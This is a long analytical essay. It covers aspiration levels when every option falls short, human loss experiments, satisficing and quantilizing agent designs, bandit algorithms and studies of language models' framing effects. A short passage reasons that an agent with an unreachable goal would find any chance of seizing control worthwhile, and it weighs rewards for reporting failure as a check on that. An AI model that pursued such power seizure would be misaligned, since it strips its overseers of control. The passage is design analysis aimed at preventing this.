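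The 47 participants in Experiment 1 were split at random between the losses and gains conditions. The losses group chose the increasing deck on 50% of trials, and the gains group on 28%. With 10 points per trial added back to make the totals comparable, the losses group averaged 2,448 points and the gains group 1,972.

At this point the simplest explanation was that losses had made people concentrate and learn the task better. In 2013 Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman had proposed the theory of loss attention, which holds that losses make people pay more attention to a task and so become more sensitive to its payoffs. In a 2015 article, *Losses as ecological guides*, Yechiam and colleagues argued that minor losses lead people to maximize their payoffs rather than avoid the losing option.

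Experiment 2 tested whether people were learning well or just wanted better payoffs. The researchers lowered every payoff from the increasing deck by another 20 points, to −55 + 5h in the gains condition and −65 + 5h in the losses condition. Anyone choosing that deck now gave up 60 points and still got only 50 back. If losses helped people to learn, the losses group should have chosen the increasing deck less often than the gains group. Among 72 new participants, the losses group chose it more often, on 33% of trials against 10%, and earned less, with an adjusted total of 488 points against 1,088.

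Pang and colleagues conclude that zero is a natural aspiration level. On this account, people in the gains condition stay with the decreasing deck because a steady payoff of 5 is good enough, while people in the losses condition find a steady −5 unacceptable and look for something that makes their payoffs rise, even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. They keep their standard, whereas Simon's searcher would eventually lower it to fit the task. But the article reports averages over the whole task, so it doesn't show whether the difference between the conditions shrank as participants got used to losing.

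### Did every option really fall short?

In the losses condition, the increasing deck loses points on nearly every trial of Experiment 1 and on every trial of Experiment 2. The decreasing deck loses points only if the participant has not chosen the increasing deck in the last ten trials. It gives zero points if they have chosen the increasing deck once in those trials, and a gain if they have chosen it twice or more. Participants in the losses condition of Experiment 2 chose the increasing deck on a third of trials, typically about three of the last ten, so the decreasing deck usually gave them about 10 points.

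The table shows where three simple policies settle. Each cell gives the average points per trial and, in brackets, the share of trials that end in a loss.

| Condition | Always decreasing | Increasing once in five | Always increasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, gains | 5 (0%) | 7 (20%) | 15 (0%) |
| Experiment 1, losses | −5 (100%) | −3 (20%) | 5 (0%) |
| Experiment 2, gains | 5 (0%) | 3 (20%) | −5 (100%) |
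| Experiment 2, losses | −5 (100%) | −7 (20%) | −15 (100%) |

In the last row, choosing the increasing deck once every five trials produces four small gains and one large loss, instead of a small loss on every trial. This lowers the average from −5 to −7, but someone who mainly wants to see fewer losses, like Zeisberger's participants, might accept that. In the gains condition there are no losses to avoid, because the decreasing deck never pays less than 5.

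Other experiments with card decks suggest that people count losses this way. In *Gain-loss frequency and final outcome in the Soochow Gambling Task*, most participants preferred decks with frequent gains over decks with a better final total. *Unhappiness Intensifies the Avoidance of Frequent Losses While Happiness Overcomes It* reports that annoyed or unhappy participants were more inclined to avoid frequent losses, whatever their size.

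If people were counting losses, a level of zero would explain part of the result without a general desire for improvement. But this does not explain Experiment 1 very well. People in the gains condition chose the increasing deck 28% of the time, and choosing it that often in the losses condition would also have kept the decreasing deck above zero. The losses group chose the increasing deck 50% of the time, so they must have had another reason to choose it.

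Of the conditions in the table, Experiment 2 best represents an aspiration level that nobody can meet. The best long-run average any policy could achieve there was −5, and participants lost about 8 points per trial. In the losses condition of Experiment 1, by contrast, a participant could average more than zero by choosing the increasing deck on more than half the trials.

### Other explanations

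Loss aversion does not explain participants' choices across both experiments. Pang and colleagues point out that the increasing deck always brings the larger immediate loss, so someone who gives losses extra weight should avoid it. A defender of loss aversion could reply that far-sighted participants compare where the two decks lead. In Experiment 1, that comparison favours the increasing deck more strongly in the losses condition, where it raises the payoff from −5 to 5. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, that rise is worth about 16 units, against 10 for the rise from 5 to 15 in the gains condition. Experiment 2 contradicts this version too, because there the increasing deck leads from −5 down to −15 in the losses condition, which is worse for a loss-averse person than the drop from 5 to −5 in the gains condition.

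Loss aversion is also less well established than its fame suggests. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite a review in which only four of 24 studies found it in choices involving equal chances of winning and losing the same amount. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* fitted several theories to 100 lottery choices per participant. It classified almost all participants under expected utility theory or a variant that reweights probabilities, neither of which needs a reference point.

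*Loss attention.* Experiment 2 rules out the claim that losses improved performance in this task. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't refute loss attention in general, because both conditions contained losses and may have raised attention equally. People can also attend to losses without avoiding them. In an experiment that Lejarraga and Hertwig describe, 94% of 166 participants spent more time looking at losses than at gains, but only about 40% made loss-averse choices.

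Under diminishing sensitivity, differences matter less the further they lie from zero, so the gap between −5 and −45 should feel smaller than the gap between 5 and −35. This would make the increasing deck seem less bad in the losses condition, and Pang and colleagues accept that it could contribute to the deck's greater use there. With the exponent of 0.88 and no loss aversion, the first gap is worth 24.4 units and the second 27.0, a difference of about a tenth. The difference is in the right direction in both experiments, but only when participants are near the bottom of the payoff range. At h = 5, where all participants started, the gap is slightly *larger* in the losses condition, at 27.9 units against 27.5. So small an effect seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the use of the increasing deck in one experiment and more than tripled it in the other.

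People might switch decks after a loss regardless of what the other deck offers. In Experiment 1, the losses group switched on 22% of trials and the gains group on 21%. In Experiment 2, the figures were 20% and 10%. Pang and colleagues attribute the gap in Experiment 2 to unusually low switching in the gains group, which rarely chose the increasing deck.

Other research does find more switching under losses. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise* analysed data from 198 people who each made 100 choices in each of 12 problems. 63% of them switched between options more often when the payoffs were losses, and 35% when they were gains. The difference was largest in early choices and had reversed by the 62nd. A rule in which people repeat a choice if its payoff was at least as good as the previous one, and tend to switch if it was worse, fitted the data much better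 than models with loss aversion. This rule can be seen as satisficing with an acceptable level that resets after every payoff. But it only compares each payoff with the one before, so its predictions would stay the same if every payoff were 10 points lower, and it cannot explain why Pang's two groups differed.

*Indecision.* The losses group chose the increasing deck on at most half the trials in both experiments. Losses may therefore have made people less sure of what to do, which also moves a rare choice closer to 50%. The model that Pang and colleagues fitted to Experiment 2 gives this some support, because its measure of how closely choices follow estimated value averaged 0.49 under losses and 1.35 under gains. Participants picking at random on every trial would have switched decks much more often than these did, so the indecision would have to take the form of long runs on one deck and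 then the other.

A task in which most people already choose the increasing deck under gains could distinguish between these two explanations. If losses make people seek improvement, even more of them should choose that deck under losses, but if losses make people indecisive, the share should fall towards 50%.

### A weight with two meanings

The evidence that people in the losses condition were seeking *improvement* comes mainly from that model. It assumes that a participant keeps two running numbers for each deck. The first is the expected payoff E, which moves a fraction α of the way towards each new payoff r:

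E ← E + α · (r − E).

The second, F, tracks how often the deck has recently done better or worse than expected. After each choice of the deck, the model multiplies F by 1 − α, then adds 1 if the payoff was at least as high as expected and subtracts 1 if it was lower. It combines the two numbers into the deck's overall value:

V = ω · E + (1 − ω) · F.

In both experiments, the average ω was higher under losses than under gains (0.86 against 0.70 in the first, 0.94 against 0.90 in the second). Pang and colleagues take this to mean that people facing losses paid more attention to whether payoffs were rising or falling, and the text of their article describes ω as the weight on frequency. But in the formula they print, shown above, ω is the weight on the expected payoff. Read literally, the formula implies that people facing losses paid *less* attention to improvement.

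The fitted numbers suggest that the formula is misprinted and the text is right. In Experiment 2 the decks differ by 60 points at any given h. The model converts a difference in V into odds by multiplying it by the 0.49 mentioned above and taking the exponential. If ω = 0.94 were the weight on expected payoff, the exponent would be 60 × 0.94 × 0.49 ≈ 28, and almost nobody in the losses condition would choose the increasing deck. If it were the weight on frequency, the expected payoffs would contribute only 60 × 0.06 × 0.49 ≈ 1.8, or odds of about six to one, which is much closer to what people did. This check is rough because it uses averages over participants and assumes that the payoffs entered the model in points. The printed rule for F also has an obvious error, since it adds 1 in both cases.

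Even on the favourable reading, the model provides only modest support. The difference between 0.90 and 0.94 is statistically significant but small. In the losses condition of Experiment 1, the model fits hardly better than an alternative without the frequency term (216.7 against 217.5 on a measure where lower is better). The model describes how the two groups differed, but its equations do not treat zero as special, and the aspiration level is the researchers' interpretation.

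### Whether zero is the level

Participants in these experiments did not state an aspiration level. Pang and colleagues inferred one because behaviour changed when the payoffs moved across zero. This is some evidence for a fixed level, because most other possible reference points would have moved with the payoffs. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) compare six rules for where people place their reference point, including the status quo and the best outcome a person can be sure of. In Pang's task, the best sure outcome falls by 10 points in the losses condition, along with all the other payoffs. A person who used it as a reference point would therefore behave the same way in both conditions, whereas a person who used a fixed point such as zero would be expected to behave differently.

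An experiment by Pang, Ross Otto and Darrell Worthy (2015) is harder to reconcile with this account. It compared a task with only losses to one with only gains. People chose the increasing option more often under losses, but the effect was minor when that option was the worse one. If people seek improvement whenever all their options fall below zero, the all-loss task should produce the strongest effect. Pang and colleagues suggest that zero stands out more when a task contains both gains and losses. That is plausible, but it makes zero a weaker standard, which people may set aside when no payoff in the task reaches it.

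A study of movement points the same way. In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, participants received scores for their movements on a scale that started at either 0 or −50. The researchers found no significant difference between how much people changed their next movement after a 10 on the first scale and after a −40 on the second, each 10 points above the minimum. When all the scores were negative, participants seem to have judged them relative to one another.

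The effect of a loss also depends on a person's goal. In *Deliberately making miskates*, people played Matching Pennies, a simple guessing game, against a computer. They played worse after losses when they were trying to win, and after wins when they were trying to lose. Failing at the task they had been set disrupted them, so a minus sign probably affects people mainly because it usually means they have failed. Pang's instructions to gain many points and lose few would have encouraged participants to see a minus sign as failure.

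Researchers can also assign an aspiration level instead of inferring it. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation* did this in a task where people repeatedly chose among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. People with a high target stayed with familiar arms more than people with a moderate target did, even though they were satisfied less often. When they did explore, they explored more narrowly. Falling short of a high standard therefore doesn't reliably make people look for new options.

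A third method is to ask people for their aspirations and pay them accordingly. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, had participants divide money between a safe bond and a risky asset. Some participants could choose freely, while others also had to state two aspirations, one in case the asset did well and one in case it failed. Each aspiration was a probability of earning €14 instead of €4. If the chosen portfolio reached the stated probability, the participant received that chance of €14, and if it fell short, they received no chance of it. Participants therefore had a reason to state the highest probability their portfolio could reach. The payoffs included no losses. Adding this procedure to Pang's task would show whether people in the losses condition set their aspiration level at zero, though asking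 for a level might also make them think of one.

### When there is a minimum to reach

Risk-sensitivity theory, which biologists developed to explain how animals forage, assumes that an animal values food by how much it raises the chance of survival. Suppose a bird needs 10 more units of food to survive the night. One patch yields 8 for certain, while another yields 0 or 16 with equal chances. Both average 8, but only the second gives the bird a chance of surviving, at 50%. If the safe patch yielded 12, the bird should choose it. So an animal should take risks when no safe option meets its survival threshold, and avoid them otherwise.

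An agent with a capped utility function makes the same calculation when it maximizes its chance of meeting a fixed level. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a similar human case, in which a patient who needs €10,000 for urgent treatment prefers a 10% chance of the full amount to a certain €2,000, although the gamble is worth only €1,000 on average.

Lejarraga and Hertwig report that experiments across the animal kingdom support the theory's predictions. The shape of the survival curve is less certain, because one version fails if animals can keep feeding or change food sources throughout the day. Animals and people also differ in what they treat as failure. Spetch, Ludvig and colleagues conclude in *The power of nothing* that pigeons' attitudes to risk come mainly from avoiding outcomes of zero, and that people's do not.

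People seem to avoid a lower limit even when there is no explicit penalty for hitting it along the way. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, participants made a series of choices in either a foraging game, where they could starve, or a casino-like version of the same task. They tried to avoid the limit in both versions, and the model that best explained their choices combined the chance of "starvation" with the expected final result. Actual hunger had no such effect in *Short-Term Fasting Selectively Influences Impulsivity in Healthy Individuals*, where 30 people made much the same gambles whether or not they had fasted.

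But risk-sensitivity theory does not justify what people did in Pang's second experiment. The bird gambles because the risky patch might put it above the threshold. In the losses condition, no long-run policy could raise a participant's average to zero, and each extra choice of the increasing deck left them about 10 points further below it.

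## What artificial agents do when every option falls short

The participants in Pang's second experiment kept trying to get above zero, although no policy could do so in the long run. An artificial agent might do the same, settle for a small loss, or take a wild gamble. An aspiration level determines only which options the agent accepts. When no option meets that level, the agent's behaviour depends on a fallback, which designers have not specified if they describe the agent simply as a satisficer.

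### Three fallbacks

The agent can keep searching, lower its level, or take the best option it has found. Simon's searcher mixes the first two.

Searching without ever lowering the level can cost more than the goal is worth. Suppose the house seller insists on more than $300,000, which no buyer will pay. Each refused offer costs $2,000, so after 125 refusals the seller has spent $250,000, as much as the average offer. A seller who starts at $310,000 and drops $5,000 after each refusal wastes only three offers and ends up with about $270,200 on average, $6,000 less than the seller who started at $295,000.

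A long search uses a lot of resources, and when the proxy is flawed it is also dangerous. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, sound plans score at most 80 and ten disastrous plans score 100. An agent that accepts only scores of 90 or more will reject every sound plan and, if it keeps searching, eventually accept a disastrous one.

Taking the best available option also leads to disaster here if the agent has examined all the plans. Lowering the level may not help, because an agent that sees all its options and lowers its level until one passes is a maximizer. If it starts at 110 and rechecks every plan at each lower level, the first plans to pass will be the ones that score 100.

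Lowering the level protects people only if the agent does it before it has examined every plan. If the agent examines plans in random order, starting with a level of 110 and lowering it by one point after each rejection, it has about a 3% chance of accepting a disastrous plan, and the sound plans it accepts score around 75 on average. If it lowers the level by ten points each time, the risk falls to about 0.6% and the average score to around 64. An agent with a fixed level of 60 does better than this on both measures, with a risk of 0.4% and an average score of 70, but its designer has to know that 60 is attainable.

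### A gamble at the zero line

Losses make the choice of fallback more important. Suppose an agent has an aspiration level of zero and two options. One is a sure loss of 5. The other is a gamble with a 10% chance of gaining 10 and a 90% chance of losing 50, for an expected payoff of

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44.

The table shows what different rules do with these options, and what they do if every payoff is 10 higher, so that the agent chooses between a sure gain of 5 and a gamble on +20 or −40. For the quantilizers, q is 0.1 and the trusted source takes the gamble 5% of the time.

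| Rule | Original payoffs | Every payoff 10 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected payoff | Sure option | Sure option |
| Accept any option with an expected payoff of at least 0 | Accepts neither | Sure option |
| Maximize the chance of ending at 0 or above | Gamble | Sure option |
| Quantilize by expected payoff | Sure option | Sure option |
| Quantilize by the chance of ending at 0 or above | Gamble half the time | Sure option |
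| Aim for an average of 0, or the nearest reachable value | Sure option | Gamble 13% of the time |

The agent that maximizes its chance of reaching zero gambles because the sure option gives it no chance. It would do the same if the bad outcome were a loss of 50,000, since it treats all outcomes below zero alike. Once every payoff is 10 higher, the sure option reaches zero and the agent takes it. The difference between the options' expected payoffs stays the same, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff makes the same choice both times.

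The hungry bird gambles for the same reason, but it dies if it falls below its threshold, whereas someone may have set an agent's threshold at zero for convenience. In Carey's Mountain Car, for example, the true score is always negative, so the agent can never reach zero.

If the level is higher still, at 15, neither option can reach it. Both then have a zero chance of success, so the same agent is indifferent between a loss of 5 and an average loss of 44.

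An impossible task also removes the protection a cap gives against attempts to seize power. If ordinary means cannot succeed, any chance of seizing control makes the attempt worthwhile for the agent. Designers do assign impossible tasks by mistake, as OpenAI did in its security tests of July 2026.

Designers could let the agent stop and report that it has found no acceptable option. The agent will choose this only if reporting is rewarded. If the reward for reporting equals the reward for success, an agent that is 99% sure of completing its task will still report failure, because that reward is certain. If success is worth 1 and reporting is worth 0.3, the agent attempts the task when its chance of success is above 30% and reports otherwise. It would refuse the 10% gamble, and it would try to seize control only if that had more than a 30% chance of working and a better chance than ordinary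 means.

Another remedy is to count the size of the shortfall by making the agent's utility equal to its payoff, capped at zero. The sure option is then worth −5 and the gamble is worth 0.1 × 0 − 0.9 × 50 = −45, so the agent takes the sure loss and is no longer reckless in this example. But below the cap it is an ordinary maximizer, so it is no longer mild.

### Quantilizers above and below the level

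A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected payoff is unaffected when every payoff rises by 10, because the ranking stays the same. It also needs no fallback, since it always has a top fraction to choose from.

Designers lose this advantage if they score actions by the chance of ending at zero or above. With the original payoffs, the gamble ranks first. Its base probability is 5%, so it fills half of the top tenth, and the quantilizer takes it half the time, for an average payoff of −24.5. That rate is ten times the base probability, the most that Taylor's bound allows. When every payoff is 10 higher, the sure option ranks first and fills the whole top tenth, so the quantilizer never takes the gamble.

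At a level of 15, both actions score zero. If the quantilizer breaks ties in proportion to the base distribution, it imitates its source and gambles only 5% of the time. This is a better fallback than the capped agent's indifference because, when actions score the same, the quantilizer does what a trusted source would do.

### Targets that the agent cannot reach

SatisfIA's aspiration-based agents can guarantee their target only if it lies within the range of expected totals they can reach. With the original payoffs, this range runs from −44 to −5, so a target of zero is infeasible. The algorithm then fails because it requires an action whose own target is at least as high as the overall target, and no action's target can be as high as zero.

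The simplest repair is to move the overall target to the nearest feasible value, here −5. The agent then takes the sure loss, which is sensible. But when a target is too high, the nearest feasible value is always the maximum, so the agent has to maximize to reach it. If a household asks for 21 apples when the shopping robot can bring home at most six, the robot will walk to the market and buy all six. That is harmless, but an agent with a temperature target just beyond its reach would use every means it has to change the temperature. Likewise, a target that is too low would make the agent minimize.

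If designers compute the range of targets from two moderate policies, a target above that range drops only to the total that the more ambitious policy achieves. The agent can then follow that policy instead of maximizing.

In the last row of the table, every payoff is 10 higher, so the possible average payoffs run from −34 to 5 and include the agent's target of zero. The sure gain of 5 exceeds that target, so the agent takes the gamble with probability 5/39, or about 13%, to bring its average down to zero. A target range from 0 to 5 would avoid this, because the sure gain would fall inside it.

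When an agent must meet targets for several quantities at once, the method of Dima and colleagues requires that at least one acceptable combination of totals be reachable. If none is, there is no obvious way to define the nearest reachable combination. Suppose the agent should buy ten apples for at most €10, but apples cost €1.50 each. If the designer measures distance in apples and euros, the nearest reachable average is about 7.7 apples for €11.54. If the designer uses cents instead of euros, the nearest is about 6.7 apples for €10. The choice of unit sets an exchange rate between apples and money, although the method was meant to avoid combining quantities into one score.

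Bad luck during a task is less of a problem. When the shopping robot's bus is late, its target drops to zero apples, so it has no reason to take risks to make up for the delay. An agent that maximized its chance of bringing home a fixed number of apples would have a reason to take those risks. This protection depends on an accurate world model. If the model wrongly includes a market that has closed down, the agent may accept a target that was infeasible from the start.

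### Learning whether the level is attainable

An agent that doesn't know the odds also has to find out whether its level can be reached. Researchers study this with the slot-machine tasks mentioned earlier, called multi-armed bandits. The standard measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best machine every time.

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, define a satisficing regret that counts only shortfalls below the level S. An arm with an average reward of at least S adds nothing to it, even if another arm pays more. Their algorithm, Sat-UCB, uses the average reward seen so far from each arm and an optimistic estimate called the upper confidence bound:

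UCB = average + √(2 · log f(t) / n), where f(t) = 1 + t · log²(t).

Here t is the current step and n is how often the agent has tried the arm. After trying every arm once, the agent follows three rules:

1. If at least one arm's average is S or higher, choose one of those arms.
2. Otherwise, if at least one arm's upper confidence bound is S or higher, choose at random among those arms.
3. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

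Suppose that after 1,000 trials arm A has an average of 0.6 from 900 trials and arm B has an average of 0.3 from 100. Their upper confidence bounds are about 0.755 and 0.764. With a level of 0.5, the agent takes A. With a level of 0.75, neither average is high enough but either arm might still be good enough, so the agent picks one at random. With a level of 0.8, probably neither arm is good enough, so the agent behaves like UCB1, a standard algorithm for finding the best arm, and tries B because its bound is slightly higher.

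Sat-UCB falls back on maximizing reward. Michel and colleagues prove that when some arm has an average reward above S, expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. When no arm does, satisficing regret grows in proportion to the number of trials, as it must for any algorithm, but ordinary regret grows only logarithmically, as it does for UCB1.

The first guarantee is weak if the level is barely attainable. For two arms with true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, the limit is about 150 at a level of 0.5 and about 20,300 at a level of 0.59. Michel and colleagues don't know whether the term that makes the limit grow so fast is necessary.

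In another test, with 20 arms whose average rewards ranged from 0 to 0.95 and an unattainable level of 1, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1. It spent its early trials choosing at random among arms that still looked promising, and caught up only over longer runs. Sat-UCB+, a variant without the random step, did much better than UCB1 at first and about equally well later. It improved as the level came closer to 0.95, where its regret hardly grew. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for this variant.

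### When exploration never settles

Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS) is another learning rule for bandits. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examine what it does under an unattainable level. RS gives each option the score

I = ρ · (r − S),

where ρ is the option's share of all trials so far, r is its average reward and S is the level. The agent always picks the option with the highest score. The table applies the formula to 100 trials of three options, at a level that two of them meet and at a level that none of them meets.

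| Option | Trials | Average reward | Score at S = 0.5 | Score at S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 0.6 | 0.075 | −0.225 |
| B | 20 | 0.7 | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | −0.015 | −0.035 |

With an aspiration level of 0.5, the agent picks A, which is good enough and familiar, although B has given higher rewards. With a level of 0.9, every option falls short, and the agent picks C, the worst of the three. The agent multiplies each option's shortfall by that option's share of the trials, which makes the shortfall of a rarely tried option look small, so an agent below its level favours whichever option it has tried least.

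Shinriki and colleagues explain this by adding S to the score, which does not change the ranking:

S + I = (1 − ρ) · S + ρ · r.

The agent behaves as if it estimated each option's reward by mixing the observed average with the level, giving the level more weight for options it has seldom tried. At a level of 0.9, it treats C as though its average reward were 0.865, although the observed average is 0.2. When the agent stops trying an option, its estimate for that option drifts back towards the level, even though the agent has kept all its data.

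If no option meets the level, this exploration goes on indefinitely. Trying C raises its share and lowers its score, so the agent moves to another option and later returns to C. The shares of trials approach values that make all the scores equal, so each share is proportional to 1/(S − r). If the averages in the table stay the same, the agent ends up choosing A 34% of the time, B 51% and C 15%. It earns about 0.59 per trial, whereas always choosing B would earn 0.7.

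The agent's choices depend heavily on how high the level is. At 0.71, just out of reach, the agent would choose B 90% of the time and lose only 0.02 per trial. As the level rises further, the agent comes closer to choosing all three options equally often. In the earlier choice between a sure −5 and a gamble averaging −44, an agent following the same formula would take the gamble in about 10% of trials and average about −9 overall.

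The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with eight options. Each option paid 1 with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0. With the level fixed at 1.0, the regret of RS rose in a straight line. A version that picks options at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/(S − r), gave almost the same result. By a rough calculation, if the eight options' chances of paying were evenly spaced from 1/9 to 8/9, the agent would lose about 0.22 per trial, compared with 0.39 if it picked every option with equal probability.

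Shinriki and colleagues then let the agent lower its level according to the evidence. Let g be the option with the highest average so far. For every other option j, the agent computes

τⱼ = exp(−nⱼ · Dⱼ) and Sⱼ = r_g + (τⱼ / (1 − τⱼ)) · (r_g − rⱼ).

Here nⱼ is the number of times the agent has tried j, and Dⱼ is the KL divergence between a payoff with chance rⱼ and one with chance r_g. The number τⱼ is small when the data give strong evidence that j is no better than g. The agent uses the largest Sⱼ as its new level, unless the original level is lower.

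In the table, g is B. Option A gives a level of about 0.723 and C gives about 0.737, so the level drops from 0.9 to 0.737. The scores are then −0.103 for A, −0.007 for B and −0.027 for C, and the agent picks B. In the simulations with an initial level of 1.0, this adjustment lowered regret below that of Sat-UCB+.

The adjustment has no proven guarantee. Earlier work proved that the regret of RS stays finite, but only for a fixed level between the best and second-best average rewards. The simulations used only payoffs of 1 or 0 with fixed probabilities. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best option, so lower regret means the agent behaves more like a maximizer. As evidence accumulates, the level falls towards the best average the agent has seen. This helps someone who wants a high reward and set the level too high by mistake, but a designer who wanted a mild agent would still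 have to keep it away from extreme options.

The researchers see a parallel between RS and animals that take risks when they are short of food, but it is loose because RS favours options the agent has seldom tried, regardless of how much their rewards vary. The hungry bird should prefer the variable patch to the steady one with the same average, whereas RS scores the two equally if the bird has visited them equally often. People in Pang's losses condition used the rarer deck more, as one might expect from RS, but Shinriki and colleagues have not fitted their model to any behavioural data.

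### Language models and losses

Language models have no stated aspiration level. Researchers have instead tested whether the models gamble more when a choice involves losses, as people often do.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between risky options. The researchers presented three basic pairs of options as gains or losses, in either order, and with either stated probabilities or a list of past results. They asked each model ten times in every condition.

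The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like an agent that maximizes expected payoff, and the leading models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that benchmark. They were insensitive to whether the choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5 with the benchmark and were highly sensitive to gains and losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

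Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed less affected by gains and losses than conversational models were. Their measure may be part of the reason. If p is the share of answers that pick a given option, the measure is one minus the average of

|p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A model gets a perfect score only if its choice reverses between the two versions. That makes sense if the loss version turns every gain into an equal loss, because the better option then becomes the worse one. But people often reverse their choice because they treat gains and losses differently. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problem, 80% chose the certain gain and only 8% chose the certain loss, yet the measure would give them a score of 0.88.

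Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios, each with a gain version and a loss version that described the same outcomes in different words. The scenarios follow the pattern of the disease problem, with 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk.

Seven cards gave more details, such as the cost and the worst case, and a model could open a set number of them at most before choosing. The six models made 11,519 choices in total. The table shows how many percentage points lower the share of safe choices was under loss wording.

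| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models gambled far more often when the text described losses. Extra information reduced the gap in most cases, but the reason is unclear. Most details on the cards counted against the gamble, and with three or four cards the models opened the one about the worst case at least 90% of the time. They may therefore have moved towards the safe option without becoming less sensitive to the wording. The prompt also had a different format when cards were available.

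For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the sentence about 400 certain deaths. The models may have recognized a textbook problem or reacted to the mention of death, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. They also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. But the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and no topic appeared in both wordings, so the comparison with the models is rough.

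Both studies found that conversational models treat gains and losses differently. They don't establish that reasoning models ignore a mere change of wording, because Ge and colleagues' measure suits a reversal of the payoffs, and Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models. The six models Chandramouli and Gernand did test date from 2024 or 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the most capable systems of late 2026.

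*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) attributes the effect to language, hypothesizing that models acquire human attitudes to risk from their training text. If so, the whole description of a situation matters, not just the words for gain and loss. Chandramouli and Gernand's results fit this hypothesis, since two paraphrases with the same numbers moved the gap by up to 50 points in one model.

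Wang (2025), in *MYOPIC LOSS AVERSION (MLA) REVISITED*, found another human pattern in agents based on the DeepSeek model, as well as in the experiment's human participants. People tend to invest less in a favourable but risky asset when they see its results often, because they see more losses. For example, a bet that wins €30 or loses €10 with equal chances shows a loss half the time if a person checks after every round, but one time in eight if they check only the total after three rounds.

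None of these four studies measures an aspiration level, a level that an outcome must reach. Ge and colleagues fit a version of prospect theory with four parameters, but these cover only attitude to risk, distortion of probabilities, and how decisively the model chooses among gains and among losses. A model that gambles when it reads about 400 deaths might be rejecting every outcome with deaths in it, which would fit Schneider's account of framing, or it might be following prospect theory, whose diminishing sensitivity also favours the gamble. Wang's result is just as ambiguous, because frequent feedback would discourage both an investor who gives losses extra weight and one who only wants to avoid ending a round below zero.

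A choice between a sure −5 and a gamble on +10 or −50 could separate these explanations. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter values and undistorted probabilities, the sure loss is worth about −9 and the gamble about −63, so a model that follows prospect theory should take the sure loss, as should a model that maximizes expected payoff. A model whose only goal is to reach zero should gamble, then switch to the sure option when the researchers add 10 to every payoff without changing the wording.
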